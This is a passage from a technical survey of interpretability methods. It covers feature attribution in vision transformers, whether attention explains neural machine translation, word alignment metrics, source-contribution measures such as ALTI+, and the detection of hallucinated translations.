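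The result for the class token is weaker than it looks, because the original feedforward networks still processed the other 49 tokens in this version of CLIP. The class token, which determines the label, could collect information from those tokens through the original attention steps, so most of the computation remained unreadable.

Even the full replacement may not be readable by a person. Each token can have up to 128 active features in each layer, so with 50 tokens and 12 layers, one photograph can have up to 76,800. Chatzoudis and colleagues mainly studied which layers contributed to the result and didn't try to name all these features. Accuracy was 80.6% when they replaced only the last feedforward network and kept the contributions of the four most important layers, and 74.9% when they dropped only the most important layer.

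### Features that change between runs

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights may learn different features. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that such features therefore do not uniquely describe what a network does. They cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which individual features were unstable, but the subspaces (sets of directions) they covered together were reproducible.

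This difference is like the earlier choice between using two numbers and using their sum and difference. One autoencoder might have separate features for wheels and bricks, while another has "wheel" and "wheel in front of bricks". Both pairs describe the same plane, so a claim about the information in that plane could hold across seeds even when a claim about one feature does not. Hu and colleagues suggest looking for what stays the same across runs and treating it as the better candidate for an explanation. Instability may matter less for practical repairs, because if removing a feature fixes an error without causing others, it is useful even if another autoencoder would have learned different features.

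### Labels and interventions

Most labels for features, like those for units, come from looking at the pictures that activate them most. Sharma inspected the top 50 patches for each feature, and the transformer study also relied on the strongest examples. Zimmermann and colleagues' harder test shows the risk, because people who had seen the photographs that most activated a unit could not reliably predict its response to slightly less extreme ones. The blind ratings in the transformer study only partly address this risk, since they measure how interpretable the pictures look, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The curves drawn at many angles address it better, because researchers used them to test the label "curve detector" on inputs chosen in advance, including ones that should not activate the feature.

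A correct label still doesn't show that the network uses the feature. Hu and colleagues distinguish between information that is present in a network, information that affects its output, and the job a component does. An intervention can show that a component affects the output without showing what its job is. The rest of the system may also adapt to the intervention. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to it. Later parts of a neural network can similarly make up for a missing attention head.

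The transformer study did test some of its features by intervention. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, and the circuit for one photograph of a freight car included a graffiti feature. The researchers removed this feature and one similarly misleading feature for each of six other categories. Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 84.9% to 84.8%. They also measured how well the classifier separated pictures that showed only the misleading cue from pictures of the real object. This score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, close to the 0.917 of a method that examines all the training photographs of each category. Earlier research had already identified shortcuts in these seven categories, so the test shows that the features were useful for a repair but not that the method would find unknown shortcuts.

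Links in the middle of a circuit need their own tests, because a circuit can give the right final score by a different route from the original network. When the researchers removed a layer's chosen features, the activations of the chosen features in later layers fell by an average of 54.5% in the ordinary classifier, compared with 35.6% in randomly chosen circuits.

Sharma compares removing a chosen feature with removing a random one, and with a run in which the autoencoder copies the activations and nothing is removed. Without the last comparison, damage from an imperfect copy could look like evidence that the feature mattered. However, Sharma selected the eight features partly because they were easy to interpret, so the results can't show how typical such features are.

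## Explaining a translation by its source words

For a translation, the counterpart of a heat map is a table with a row for each word of the translation and a column for each source word. Each cell holds a score for how much the source word contributed to the word of the translation. Encoder-decoder models seemed to supply such a table without extra computation, because their attention weights already have this form.

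### The attention table

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) shows the weights an English–French system put on source words as grids of grey squares, with lighter squares for higher weights. When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it put the highest weight on "Area" while writing "zone", and then moved back one English word at a time. In another sentence, it translated "the man" as "l'homme". French has several words for "the" (le, la, les and l'), and the right one depends on the noun. While writing "l'", the system put weight on both "the" and "man", whereas a traditional word alignment would link "l'" only to "the".

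The table looked like an explanation partly because it resembled the old word alignments and partly because the network uses the weights to translate. But each weight applies to the encoder's vector for a position in the sentence, and the vector for "Area" also contains information about the words around it. The evidence was also limited, since Bahdanau and colleagues showed four sentences, three of them chosen at random. Belinkov and Glass note that researchers often judge such visualisations only by looking at examples.

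### Weights on the wrong word

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared the attention weights of six recurrent systems with word alignments from fast-align, a statistical program. They counted how often the source word with the highest weight was the one that fast-align had linked to the translated word. The two agreed 73% to 78% of the time for five of the systems, but only 15% of the time for German to English. In the example sentence from that system, all the high weights seem to be one position away from the right word.

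The German–English system still translated well. Koehn and Knowles know of no intuitive explanation for the shift, but they note that each encoder vector contains information from the whole sentence. A decoder could therefore learn to get a word's meaning from its neighbour's vector. Anyone who read this table as an explanation would name the wrong source word nearly every time.

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) object in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* that the decoder computes attention weights before it chooses the next word, so even weights that look right don't depend on which word it chooses. Suppose it has written "Die Geschichte ist ein" and could continue with "großer", from "great", or "Lehrer", from "teacher". The attention weights are the same in both cases. Attention rollout has the same limitation for images.

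Departures from the alignment may also be useful to the network. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) compared attention with human alignments for different parts of speech in a German–English system. The attention weights followed the human links fairly closely for nouns, but the average mismatch was almost twice as large for verbs. The weights for verbs were also spread over more words, although people had linked verbs to only 1.2 source words on average. Yet the system predicted verbs better than nouns. Ghader and Monz conclude that the system needs other parts of the sentence, such as the subject, to translate a verb. That is plausible, but verbs may also be easier to guess from the translation so far, in which case it would matter less where the attention went.

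### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation*, a 2019 paper by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, started a wider dispute. They studied recurrent networks that classified texts (including film reviews, news articles and medical records), answered questions, or judged whether one sentence followed from another. The attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out a word. For many texts, Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that produced almost the same output. If a network calls a review negative whether its attention is on "terrible" or on "the", a high weight on "terrible" doesn't show that the word determined the classification.

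Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year with *Attention is not not Explanation*, which used several of the same classification tasks. They objected that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each text, while a real network computes its weights using the same parameters for every text. They trained whole networks to give the same answers as the originals with different weights. They also gave the weights to a simpler classifier that saw each word without its context. The original weights helped this classifier more than the alternative ones, so they contained useful information about the task. On some tasks, a network with equal weights for all words did about as well as one with learned attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that such tasks can't settle the question.

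The two results are compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that a network's answer often doesn't depend on one particular set of weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that this doesn't make the learned weights meaningless. Neither tested translation, where a decoder needs different source words at each step and probably depends more on its attention weights. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports a similar experiment on a recurrent translation system. With deliberately altered weights, the system still produced about two thirds of the function words, such as articles and prepositions, but only about a fifth of the content words. The attention table is therefore a particularly weak explanation for words like "ein". It may be a better one for words like "Lehrer", but even when the system depends on its weights to produce a word, the highest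 weight isn't necessarily on the source word a reader would expect.

### Alignment error rate

To compare attention with other methods, researchers usually turn each table into a word alignment and measure its alignment error rate. Human annotators first mark some links between words as sure and others as merely possible. If A is the set of links that a method proposes, S the sure links, and P the possible links (including the sure ones), then

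AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

For example, take "History is great" and its translation "Die Geschichte ist großartig". The sure links are history–Geschichte, is–ist and great–großartig. The link history–Die is merely possible, because the English sentence has no article. A method that picks one source word for each German word might link "Die" and "Geschichte" to "history", and "ist" and "großartig" to "is". Of these four links, two are sure and three are possible (sure links also count as possible), so the error rate is 1 − (2 + 3)/(4 + 3) = 2/7, or about 29%. Linking "großartig" to "great" instead would reduce the error rate to zero. It would stay at zero if the method also left out history–Die, since the measure doesn't penalise omitting a merely possible link.

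Ghader and Monz compared attention with human word alignments on 508 German–English sentence pairs. They linked each translated word to the source word with the highest attention weight. The error rate was 60% for a simple recurrent system and 37% for one in which each attention step could use the result of the previous one. It was 31% for GIZA++, a statistical alignment program from the phrase-based era.

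### Gradients and missing words

Ding and colleagues instead used the gradient of the output word's probability, which avoids relying on weights that don't depend on that word. Each source word enters the network as a vector, so its score is the sum of gradient × input over the vector's entries. They also tried SmoothGrad with 30 noisy copies of the word vectors. The table shows percentage error rates for German-to-English translation when the systems were forced to produce the human translation.

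| | Convolutional | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Gradient × input | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Gradient × input with SmoothGrad | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

On the same sentences, fast-align scored 28.4 and GIZA++ 21.0. Without noise, the transformer's gradients were almost useless for alignment, probably because its output is so nonlinear that the slope at one point is little use for predicting the effect of larger changes. Adding the same noise to attention didn't help (55.8 for the transformer), so the improvement didn't come from averaging alone. The team had tuned the amount of noise on 30 of the test sentences, using the transformer, which may make the 36.4 look slightly better than it should.

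*On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of removing a source word. The method, called prediction difference, is occlusion applied to a sentence. It replaces the source word's vector with zeros and scores the word by how much the probability of the translated word falls. Suppose the decoder gives "großer" a probability of 0.6, which falls to 0.05 without "great" and to 0.5 without "teacher". The scores are 0.55 and 0.1, so the method links "großer" to "great". Replacing the source word with 50 random words and averaging the results gave almost the same error rate as using zeros, but took much more computation.

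In a six-layer transformer for German to English, attention had an error rate of 54% in its best layer and 94% in its last. Linking each word to the source word with which it was most strongly associated in the training sentences gave 53%, without using a network. Prediction difference gave 43%. For Chinese to English, the best attention layer had an error rate of 45% and prediction difference 42%. Fast-align had lower error rates than attention and prediction difference on both language pairs, with 27% for German to English and 37% for Chinese to English.

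These tests used human translations, which could include words that the network might never have produced. Li and colleagues therefore had people align 200 of the Chinese–English system's own translations. On these, prediction difference had an error rate of 20%, compared with 25% for fast-align. This test is small but more relevant, because an explanation should normally cover the translation that the system produced.

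Prediction difference needs one extra run of the network for each source word, so "History is a great teacher." needs six, counting the full stop. *Leveraging Neural Machine Translation for Word Alignment* (2021) reports that this kind of method took an average of 1.5 seconds per sentence pair on an ordinary processor, while variants that also delete or replace words in the translation took 46 seconds.

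In *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019) extended the transformer with a layer that predicts the next word from the source sentence alone. Once the target word is known, they adjust the layer's attention weights to make that word more probable, and read the alignment from the adjusted weights. The alignments were about as good as those of GIZA++ on two data sets. However, they show which source words the added layer needs, and the original decoder may need different ones because it also uses the words already written.

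### Good alignments and faithful explanations

People who align a sentence by hand decide which words mean the same thing, without looking at the network. A low error rate therefore shows that an explanation is plausible, meaning that it agrees with human judgment. GIZA++, which never uses the translation network, had the lowest error rate in Ding and colleagues' comparison. Yet its links can't describe how a network produced its translation, because they would be the same for any network that produced the same translation.

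An explanation can be scored as wrong even when it correctly identifies what affected the network. To choose "ein" over "eine", a system may rely on "teacher", whose German translation is masculine. If removing "teacher" lowers the probability of "ein" more than removing "a" does, prediction difference will link "ein" to "teacher". This would count as an error because the human alignment links "ein" to "a".

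In a real example from Ding and colleagues, the German word "nur" ("only") had no counterpart in the English translation, and its presence strongly lowered the probability of "should". An older gradient method, which ignores whether an influence is positive or negative, gave "nur" a high score for "should". The score correctly showed that "nur" influenced the network, but it counts as an alignment error because nobody would link the two words. Ding and colleagues note that such errors can come from the network, the explanation method or real ambiguity about which words correspond. They suggest testing explanation methods on simpler tasks with a clear right answer, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

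Alignments can still be useful for finding mistakes. When Li and colleagues' German–English system predicted each next word of the human translation, its first choice was wrong for 36% of the words that prediction difference had aligned wrongly and 24% of those it had aligned correctly. Hard words could cause both kinds of error, so this doesn't show that one leads to the other. Prediction difference also did much worse, with an error rate of 65%, on words that depended more on the translation so far than on the source. Alignments leave out the influence of the translation so far, and the method still has to link these words to source words.

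### Explaining a translation service from outside

All of these methods need the network's weights or at least its probabilities, which a commercial translation service may not provide. David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed a method in 2017 that needs only the translated text. It has three steps:

1. A separate network writes many variations of the source sentence that stay close to its meaning, and the service translates them all.
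2. For every word of the original translation, a logistic regression estimates how its chance of appearing depends on which of the original source words are present.
3. A program treats the estimates as weighted links between source words and translated words, and divides them into groups so that strong links stay inside a group. It takes the uncertainty of each estimate into account.

Suppose one variation of the example sentence is "History is a great school". The German becomes "Die Geschichte ist eine große Schule", so replacing "teacher" changes "ein", "großer" and "Lehrer" together. With enough variations, the method might put "a great teacher" and "ein großer Lehrer" in one group, and "history" and "Die Geschichte" in another. These groups show how "ein" depends on "teacher" better than a table with one link per word.

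Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied the method to English–German translations by a commercial service, a neural system and a person. They could include the person because the method makes no assumptions about the translator's inner workings. Li and colleagues point out that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola demonstrated the method on selected sentences and didn't evaluate it on a whole test set. The result also depends on the variations. If "great" and "teacher" always change together, the regression can't separate their effects.

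### Teaching a student network with explanations

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation via Attention-Guided Knowledge Distillation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) tested explanations without using human alignments. They reasoned that if an explanation captures how a trained network (the teacher) gets from source to translation, it should help an untrained one (the student) produce the same translation.

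The team used two teachers, Marian-MT with about 74 million weights and mBART with 610 million, to translate German, French and Arabic into English. They computed tables of source-word scores with eight methods and rescaled the scores for each target word to run from 0 to 1. The student, a new transformer of the same design as Marian-MT, learned from 220,000 sentence pairs per language together with their tables E. The tables changed its attention scores before the softmax. In the version that worked best, the program multiplied the two element by element:

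softmax((QKᵀ/√d) ⊙ E) V

The other versions added the table to the scores, averaged the two, or replaced the scores with the table. At test time, the student received a new source sentence and its table and produced a translation.

One of the eight methods, value zeroing, deals with a weakness of raw attention, which is that a high weight has little effect if the value vector it multiplies is small. The program sets the value vector of token j to zero, leaves the queries and keys alone, and measures how much the vector at position i changes direction:

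C(i, j) = 1 − cos(x_i without j, x_i)

If the vector is (1, 1) normally and (1, 0) without token j, the cosine is 0.71 and the score is 0.29. Another method, layer gradient × activation, applies gradient × input to the output of the encoder's last layer. DeepLIFT compares each layer's activations with those for a reference input, and gradient SHAP averages gradients over random reference points.

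The table shows the student's BLEU scores for German to English with multiplication. BLEU measures the overlap between two translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The student had to match a human translation in the first two columns and the teacher's translation in the third.

| Explanation given to the student | Marian-MT, human translation | mBART, human translation | Marian-MT, teacher's translation |
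|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 26.1 | 54.6 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 | 59.7 |
| Gradient × input | 33.7 | 28.2 | 66.5 |
| Plain gradient | 33.8 | 28.4 | 66.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 28.4 | 66.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 | 67.3 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 37.7 | 32.2 | 70.0 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 | 74.2 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 39.0 | 75.4 |

Attention, value zeroing and layer gradient × activation also helped most for French and Arabic. With mBART as the teacher, attention helped much less than value zeroing. mBART puts most of its attention weight on the last source token, whatever it is generating. For German, its attention tables made the student slightly worse in the three versions without multiplication.

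The gradient methods may have been at a disadvantage because the team reduced each word's gradient vector to its length, which discards the sign, and didn't use SmoothGrad. Ding and colleagues had found both the sign and the smoothing important for alignments. The choice of layer also mattered, since layer gradient × activation beat gradient × input mainly because it took its scores from a later point in the network. The ranking therefore compares eight specific implementations more than the ideas behind them.

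### Whether the tables leak the answer

Each table has a column for every word of the correct translation, so the program needs that translation to compute the table. The German sentence "Die Geschichte ist ein großer Lehrer." can mean "History is a great teacher." or "The story is a great teacher." If a table has six columns and the first points to "Geschichte", the student can infer that the translation has six tokens and begins with the noun, which rules out "The story". The table thus reveals part of the answer, much as the shape of the holes in a retraining test can reveal the object in a photograph.

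Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that the tables depend on the correct translation, and they use the scores only to rank explanation methods, not to measure translation quality. The size of the gains supports this caution. With value zeroing tables from mBART, the score for Arabic rose from 40.7 to 74.4. Much of this gain probably comes from information about the correct translation, because a sentence usually has many good translations and the source alone doesn't show which wording the human translator chose.

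Further evidence for this is that the tables helped most in the encoder's self-attention, which relates source words to other source words. Because the program combines the tables element by element, a score for the third word of the translation there changes the attention to the third word of the source. That makes little sense as an alignment, but the student could still learn to get information about the translation from the table. Nourbakhsh and colleagues themselves suggest that the encoder benefits from information about words yet to come. In the decoder's attention to the source, where the tables' rows and columns do match those of the attention, the tables seldom helped and often did harm. The team attributes this to the student sometimes writing a different word from the expected one, after which the remaining columns no longer match its translation.

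As a check, the team gave the student random tables, which lowered the German score by 2.8 points, and nearly diagonal ones, which lowered it by 4.2, so the gains require meaningful tables. But these tables contain little or no information about the correct wording, so the check can't show whether the real tables explain the translation faithfully or leak the correct wording. Using the teacher's own translation as the target doesn't settle this either, because the program computes those tables from the translation that the student has to reproduce.

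The team also trained another transformer to predict each method's tables from the source sentence and its translation. The better it identified a method's three highest-scoring source words for each target word, the more that method's tables helped the student, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97 across the eight methods. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that a student benefits from tables that a transformer can reproduce. But if another network can predict a table from the two sentences, the table may reflect which words correspond more than how this particular teacher works.

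A comparison with tables from fast-align or GIZA++, which use both sentences but not the teacher, would help to settle whether the teacher's tables are faithful. If the aligners' tables helped the student as much as attention and value zeroing did, the test would be measuring how well a table describes the sentence pair. If the teacher's tables helped more, especially in reproducing the teacher's mistakes, that would be much better evidence of faithfulness.

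## Source text, previous output and invented translations

A table of source-word scores shows which source words mattered most for a translated word, but usually not how much the source mattered overall. When a decoder produces "Lehrer", it depends on both the English sentence and the prefix, "Die Geschichte ist ein großer". Even if nearly all the influence came from the prefix, some source word would still have the highest score. Attention has the same problem, because the weights over the source always add up to 1, however little the decoder uses the result. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much of each prediction comes from the source. A very low share might be a sign of a hallucinated translation, which is fluent but detached from the source.

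### Dividing each prediction between source and prefix

Relevance propagation suits this question because it divides up a fixed total. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Elena Voita, Rico Sennrich and Ivan Titov set the score of the most probable next token to 1 and passed it backwards through a transformer. At every decoder layer, part of the relevance crosses over to the encoder and ends up on the source tokens. The rest ends up on the prefix, so for the token at position t

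R_t(source) + R_t(prefix) = 1

The source gets the full 1 for the first token, which has no prefix.

The team trained English–French models on 1 to 30 million sentence pairs and averaged the shares over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source share fell as the translation grew longer and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence marker. They reason that a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to use next, while keeping the translation fluent takes more attention. Models trained on more data had higher source shares and concentrated them on fewer words.

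During training, the source share first fell, then rose, and then changed only slowly. This may be because the network learns common French word sequences before it learns to match them to the English. After about 20,000 batches of training examples, the contributions were close to their final values.

When the team also replaced the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence, the source share dropped at every position, even if the false prefix was a single token. In ordinary training the prefix always comes from a human translation, so a network never learns to recover from a bad prefix. A model trained on its own complete translations kept a higher source share after a false prefix, which supports this explanation.

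These shares depend on the propagation rule. Voita and colleagues counted only positive contributions because maps that also included negative ones did not look reasonable to them. Because this choice rests on plausibility, the trends are more trustworthy than any single figure. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) proposes a simpler measure, which is how much the output probability varies when random noise is added to the source vectors or the prefix vectors.

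### ALTI+ step by step

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALTI+. This method works forwards through the layers and takes less computation. It resembles attention rollout but replaces the attention weights with a measure of what each input adds to a layer's output.

Once the attention weights are known, the output y of an attention step is a sum with one vector T_j for each input j, plus a constant. An input counts for more if its vector is closer to the output:

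c_j = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − T_j‖) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − T_k‖)

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose a model with two decoder layers is translating "great teacher", has written "großer" and is about to write "Lehrer". In the second layer, the output is (6, 4), so ‖y‖ is 10.

| Input | Vector | Distance from output | 10 − distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's vector for "great" | (1, 0) | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
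| Encoder's vector for "teacher" | (3, 1) | 6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Decoder's own state | (2, 3) | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

An input that pulled against the output, such as (−1, 0), would have a distance of 11 and a share of zero.

The decoder's own state comes from self-attention over the prefix, and the same formula divides its 0.5 among the prefix positions. Let 0.1 go to the start marker and 0.4 to "großer". The vectors at these positions have already passed through the first decoder layer, where they picked up information from the source. If 60% of the start marker's vector and 50% of the vector for "großer" came from the source, then

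source share = 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.76

and the prefix gets the remaining 0.24. The second layer alone would have suggested an even split. In a deeper network, the program repeats this step for each layer.

To divide the source share among words, the program also has to undo the mixing in the encoder. If the encoder's vector for "teacher" is 70% "teacher" and 30% "great", and its vector for "great" is 80% "great" and 20% "teacher", the direct 0.5 becomes 0.30 for "teacher" and 0.20 for "great". In an actual German–English model, only 41% of an encoder vector came from the word at the same position.

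ALTI+ stops before the softmax used to choose the next word, so its scores, like attention weights, are the same whether the decoder then outputs "Lehrer" or another word.

Ferrando and colleagues also provoked hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word marker into the prefix. They counted a translation as a hallucination if its BLEU score was at least 20 without the marker and at most 3 with it. The source share fell steeply in these translations. Because the hallucinations were provoked, the result did not show whether the source share also falls when a system hallucinates on its own.

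### Hallucinated translations in ordinary use

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, studied hallucinations that a system produced without such interference. Some are fully detached from the source. A German sentence about opening the windows of a hotel room to admire the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Others are strongly detached but keep a detail or two. A complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." Oscillatory hallucinations repeat themselves, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." The researchers did not count wrong names or missing passages as hallucinations, because these are failed attempts to translate the source.

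Earlier studies had reported hallucinations in 0.2% to 2% of translations, often with noisy data or weaker systems. To find enough of them, Guerreiro and colleagues trained a transformer on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million German–English sentence pairs and used it to translate the rest. After filtering out poor data, they had about 1.3 million translations. For each of several detection methods, they generally took the 250 most suspicious translations and another 250 from the 5,000 most suspicious. Professional translators labelled the resulting 3,415 translations and judged 2,048 to be correct, 294 to be hallucinations (118 of them fully detached), and 1,073 to have other errors.

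Hallucinations make up 9% of this set only because the team was looking for them. The set also leaves out any hallucination that none of the methods flagged. The translators judged only the texts, so their labels don't show whether the network had ignored the source.

The causes of invented translations are only partly known. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) produced detached and oscillatory output by adding particular kinds of noise to the training data. In the German–English set, only four of 44 distinct fully detached translations were exact copies of training sentences, though the others contained long passages common in the training data.

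Many hallucinations were also unstable. Guerreiro and colleagues generated ten alternatives for each of 200 suspicious translations, with random parts of the network switched off, and used a quality-estimation model to choose the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, so the network was able to translate most of the sentences.

### Detectors on the German–English set

The simplest detector uses the probabilities that the network computes anyway. It averages their logarithms over the L tokens of the translation:

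(1/L) Σ_t log p(y_t | y_<t, x)

With the token probabilities used earlier (0.7, 0.9, 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.85), "Die Geschichte ist ein großer Lehrer" has an average log-probability of −0.23. If every token had a probability of only 0.2, the average would be −1.61. Among the methods that need no human translation, this one found the most hallucinations.

Attention patterns gave mixed results as a way to detect hallucinations. Nearly all the translations in which most of the attention went to the end-of-sentence marker were correct, although many researchers had assumed that this pattern meant the network was ignoring the source. Results from ALTI+ suggest that this is because more information flows from the prefix when the marker gets more attention, and correct translations also contain words that depend mainly on the prefix. Counting the source words that received little attention worked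 much better, but it found few hallucinations that the probability score had missed.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested the source share from ALTI+, averaged over the words of each translation, against the probability score and four outside models. COMET-QE estimates translation quality without a human translation. LASER and LaBSE turn sentences in different languages into vectors and measure how similar the vectors are. The XNLI model estimates whether the source and the translation imply each other.

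In the table, AUC is the chance, in percent, that a detector scores a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't one, so guessing gives 50. Precision is the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | AUC, fully detached | Precision, all hallucinations | Precision, fully detached |
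|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 83.0 | 93.5 | 13.9 | 31.0 |
| ALTI+ source share | 84.9 | 98.7 | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 98.5 | 25.9 | 70.3 |
| XNLI | 90.9 | 98.7 | 24.1 | 60.4 |
| LASER | 79.4 | 91.2 | 14.4 | 20.8 |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 66.1 | 14.2 | 6.0 |

The source share detects fully detached hallucinations about as well as the best outside models, and with twice the precision of the probability score. This is good evidence that the network made little use of the source when it generated these hallucinations.

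For all hallucinations together, the source share is much less useful. Dale and colleagues count 323 hallucinations in the set, so flagging every translation would give a precision of 9.5%, not far below the source share's 12.5%. They suggest that averaging makes the source share less useful, since a few invented words hardly change the mean over a long sentence. Precision in ordinary use could be quite different, because hallucinations are rarer there but most correct translations would look less suspicious.

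### Eighteen translation directions

These results came from one system and one language pair. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) tested the detectors on NLLB-200, a multilingual translation model, in 18 translation directions that included Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. Professional translators labelled between 144 and 197 translations per direction. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probability score averaged 0.79 across the directions, LaBSE 0.78 and the source share 0.74. LaBSE did well on widely used languages but much worse on those with little training data, where the XNLI model was close to chance.

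An attention-based detector did worst. In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) measured how far a translation's attention pattern differs from those of good translations, and reported that this method beat all earlier detectors that use only the translation model. The HalOmi team nearly matched their scores on the original data, but the method scored 0.53 across the 18 directions. NLLB-200 puts about 75% of its attention on the end-of-sentence marker in most heads, which may hide more useful differences, but leaving out the marker did not help much.

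HalOmi also provoked hallucinations by multiplying the output of the decoder's attention to the source by 0.3. On these translations, the source share scored 0.83 and the probability score 0.72. But this change directly reduces what the source contributes, so the test was almost bound to favour a detector that measures source contributions. This is a good reason to be careful with results on provoked hallucinations.

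ALTI+ did better at locating errors within a sentence, beating the probability score at picking out individual invented words. It was also the best detector of omissions when used in reverse, to measure how much each source word contributed to the whole translation, with 0.77 against 0.56 for the probability score.

In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) built a detector from patterns in the contributions. It outperformed quality-estimation classifiers and large pretrained models on English–Chinese and German–English. Results from two language pairs are limited evidence, since several earlier rankings changed in HalOmi.

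### Errors that depend on the source

The source share measures whether the network used the source, which it can do and still mistranslate. If a system translates "teacher" as "Schüler" (pupil), the source may contribute as much as it would to the correct "Lehrer". In the German–English set, translations with ordinary errors had about the same source shares as correct ones. Partly invented translations fell into two groups, one resembling full hallucinations and the other ordinary errors.

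Some English–Spanish examples from HalOmi show where the signal works and where it fails. A timestamp from 2010 became a sentence about a social security bill, with a source share of 0.23. "Bye," became "Hasta luego, amigo." The word "amigo" is invented, but the source share was 0.58, the same as for "Dios mío", a correct translation of "Jeez", so no threshold on the source share could separate the two.

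The same weakness appears when a program uses the source share to choose among alternative translations. Dale and colleagues had three people judge the results for 200 sentences, most of which had a faulty original translation. Choosing by source share reduced hallucinations about as much as choosing by COMET-QE. However, only 49% of the translations chosen by source share were correct, which was more than the 20% of original translations but less than the 56% of those chosen by LaBSE.

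### Hallucinated translations by language models

Language models make somewhat different mistakes from conventional translation models. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) found that conventional multilingual models had hallucination rates well above 10% in some translation directions, mostly with languages that have little training data. ChatGPT's hallucinations were mostly output in the wrong language, text that ran on too long, or failed attempts to translate. A source share might not reveal such faults. For example, the Russian translations produced instead of Kazakh ones at WMT26 could depend on every word of the source.

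A language model's prompt may also contain instructions and example translations, so a low source share doesn't mean that the rest came from the prefix. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) applied ALTI to Llama-2 and to Tower, a version of Llama-2 with further training on translations, using prompts with five example translations. In Llama-2, the first example contributed more than any other in over 95% of cases, including many in which the translation was normal.

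The team had a larger language model label the outputs to find hallucinations. The table shows how well a low source share identified fully detached hallucinations in the translation directions with enough cases to test.

| Model and direction | Hallucinations | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Tower, German to English | 11 | 97.3 |
| Tower, English to Russian | 10 | 88.7 |
| Llama-2, English to Russian | 23 | 52.3 |

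Tower's hallucinations were usually exact copies of an example translation in the prompt. In one of them, the sentence being translated contributed only about a quarter as much as the source side of the copied example. Llama-2 rarely copied examples, and the source share detected its hallucinations barely better than guessing. This evidence therefore suggests that source contribution can still detect hallucinations by language models, but mainly when they copy an example. The scores are rough because there were so few cases, and both models have only 7 billion weights.

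*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about factual questions. It argues that internal signals separate true answers from false ones only when the model produces the two by different mechanisms. Copying an example is a different mechanism from translating, but choosing "Schüler" instead of "Lehrer" may involve the same mechanism as translating correctly.

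*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) tests outside detectors of hallucinations, comparing language models with a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. For French to English, the implication model scored 0.88 out of 1. Llama-3-8B averaged 0.61, ranging from 0.53 to 0.73 depending on the wording of the English prompt.

*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a detector to find hallucinated translations, then trains models to prefer better translations over them. Hallucinations are so rare in these models that collecting enough examples required translating huge amounts of text. The training cut the hallucination rate by an average of 96%, and by 89% in three languages it did not include. The tests covered only translation out of English.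 The method can only teach a model to avoid hallucinations that the detector recognises, so the reduction may not extend to invented details that the detector misses.

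## What encoder-decoder translation models store about language

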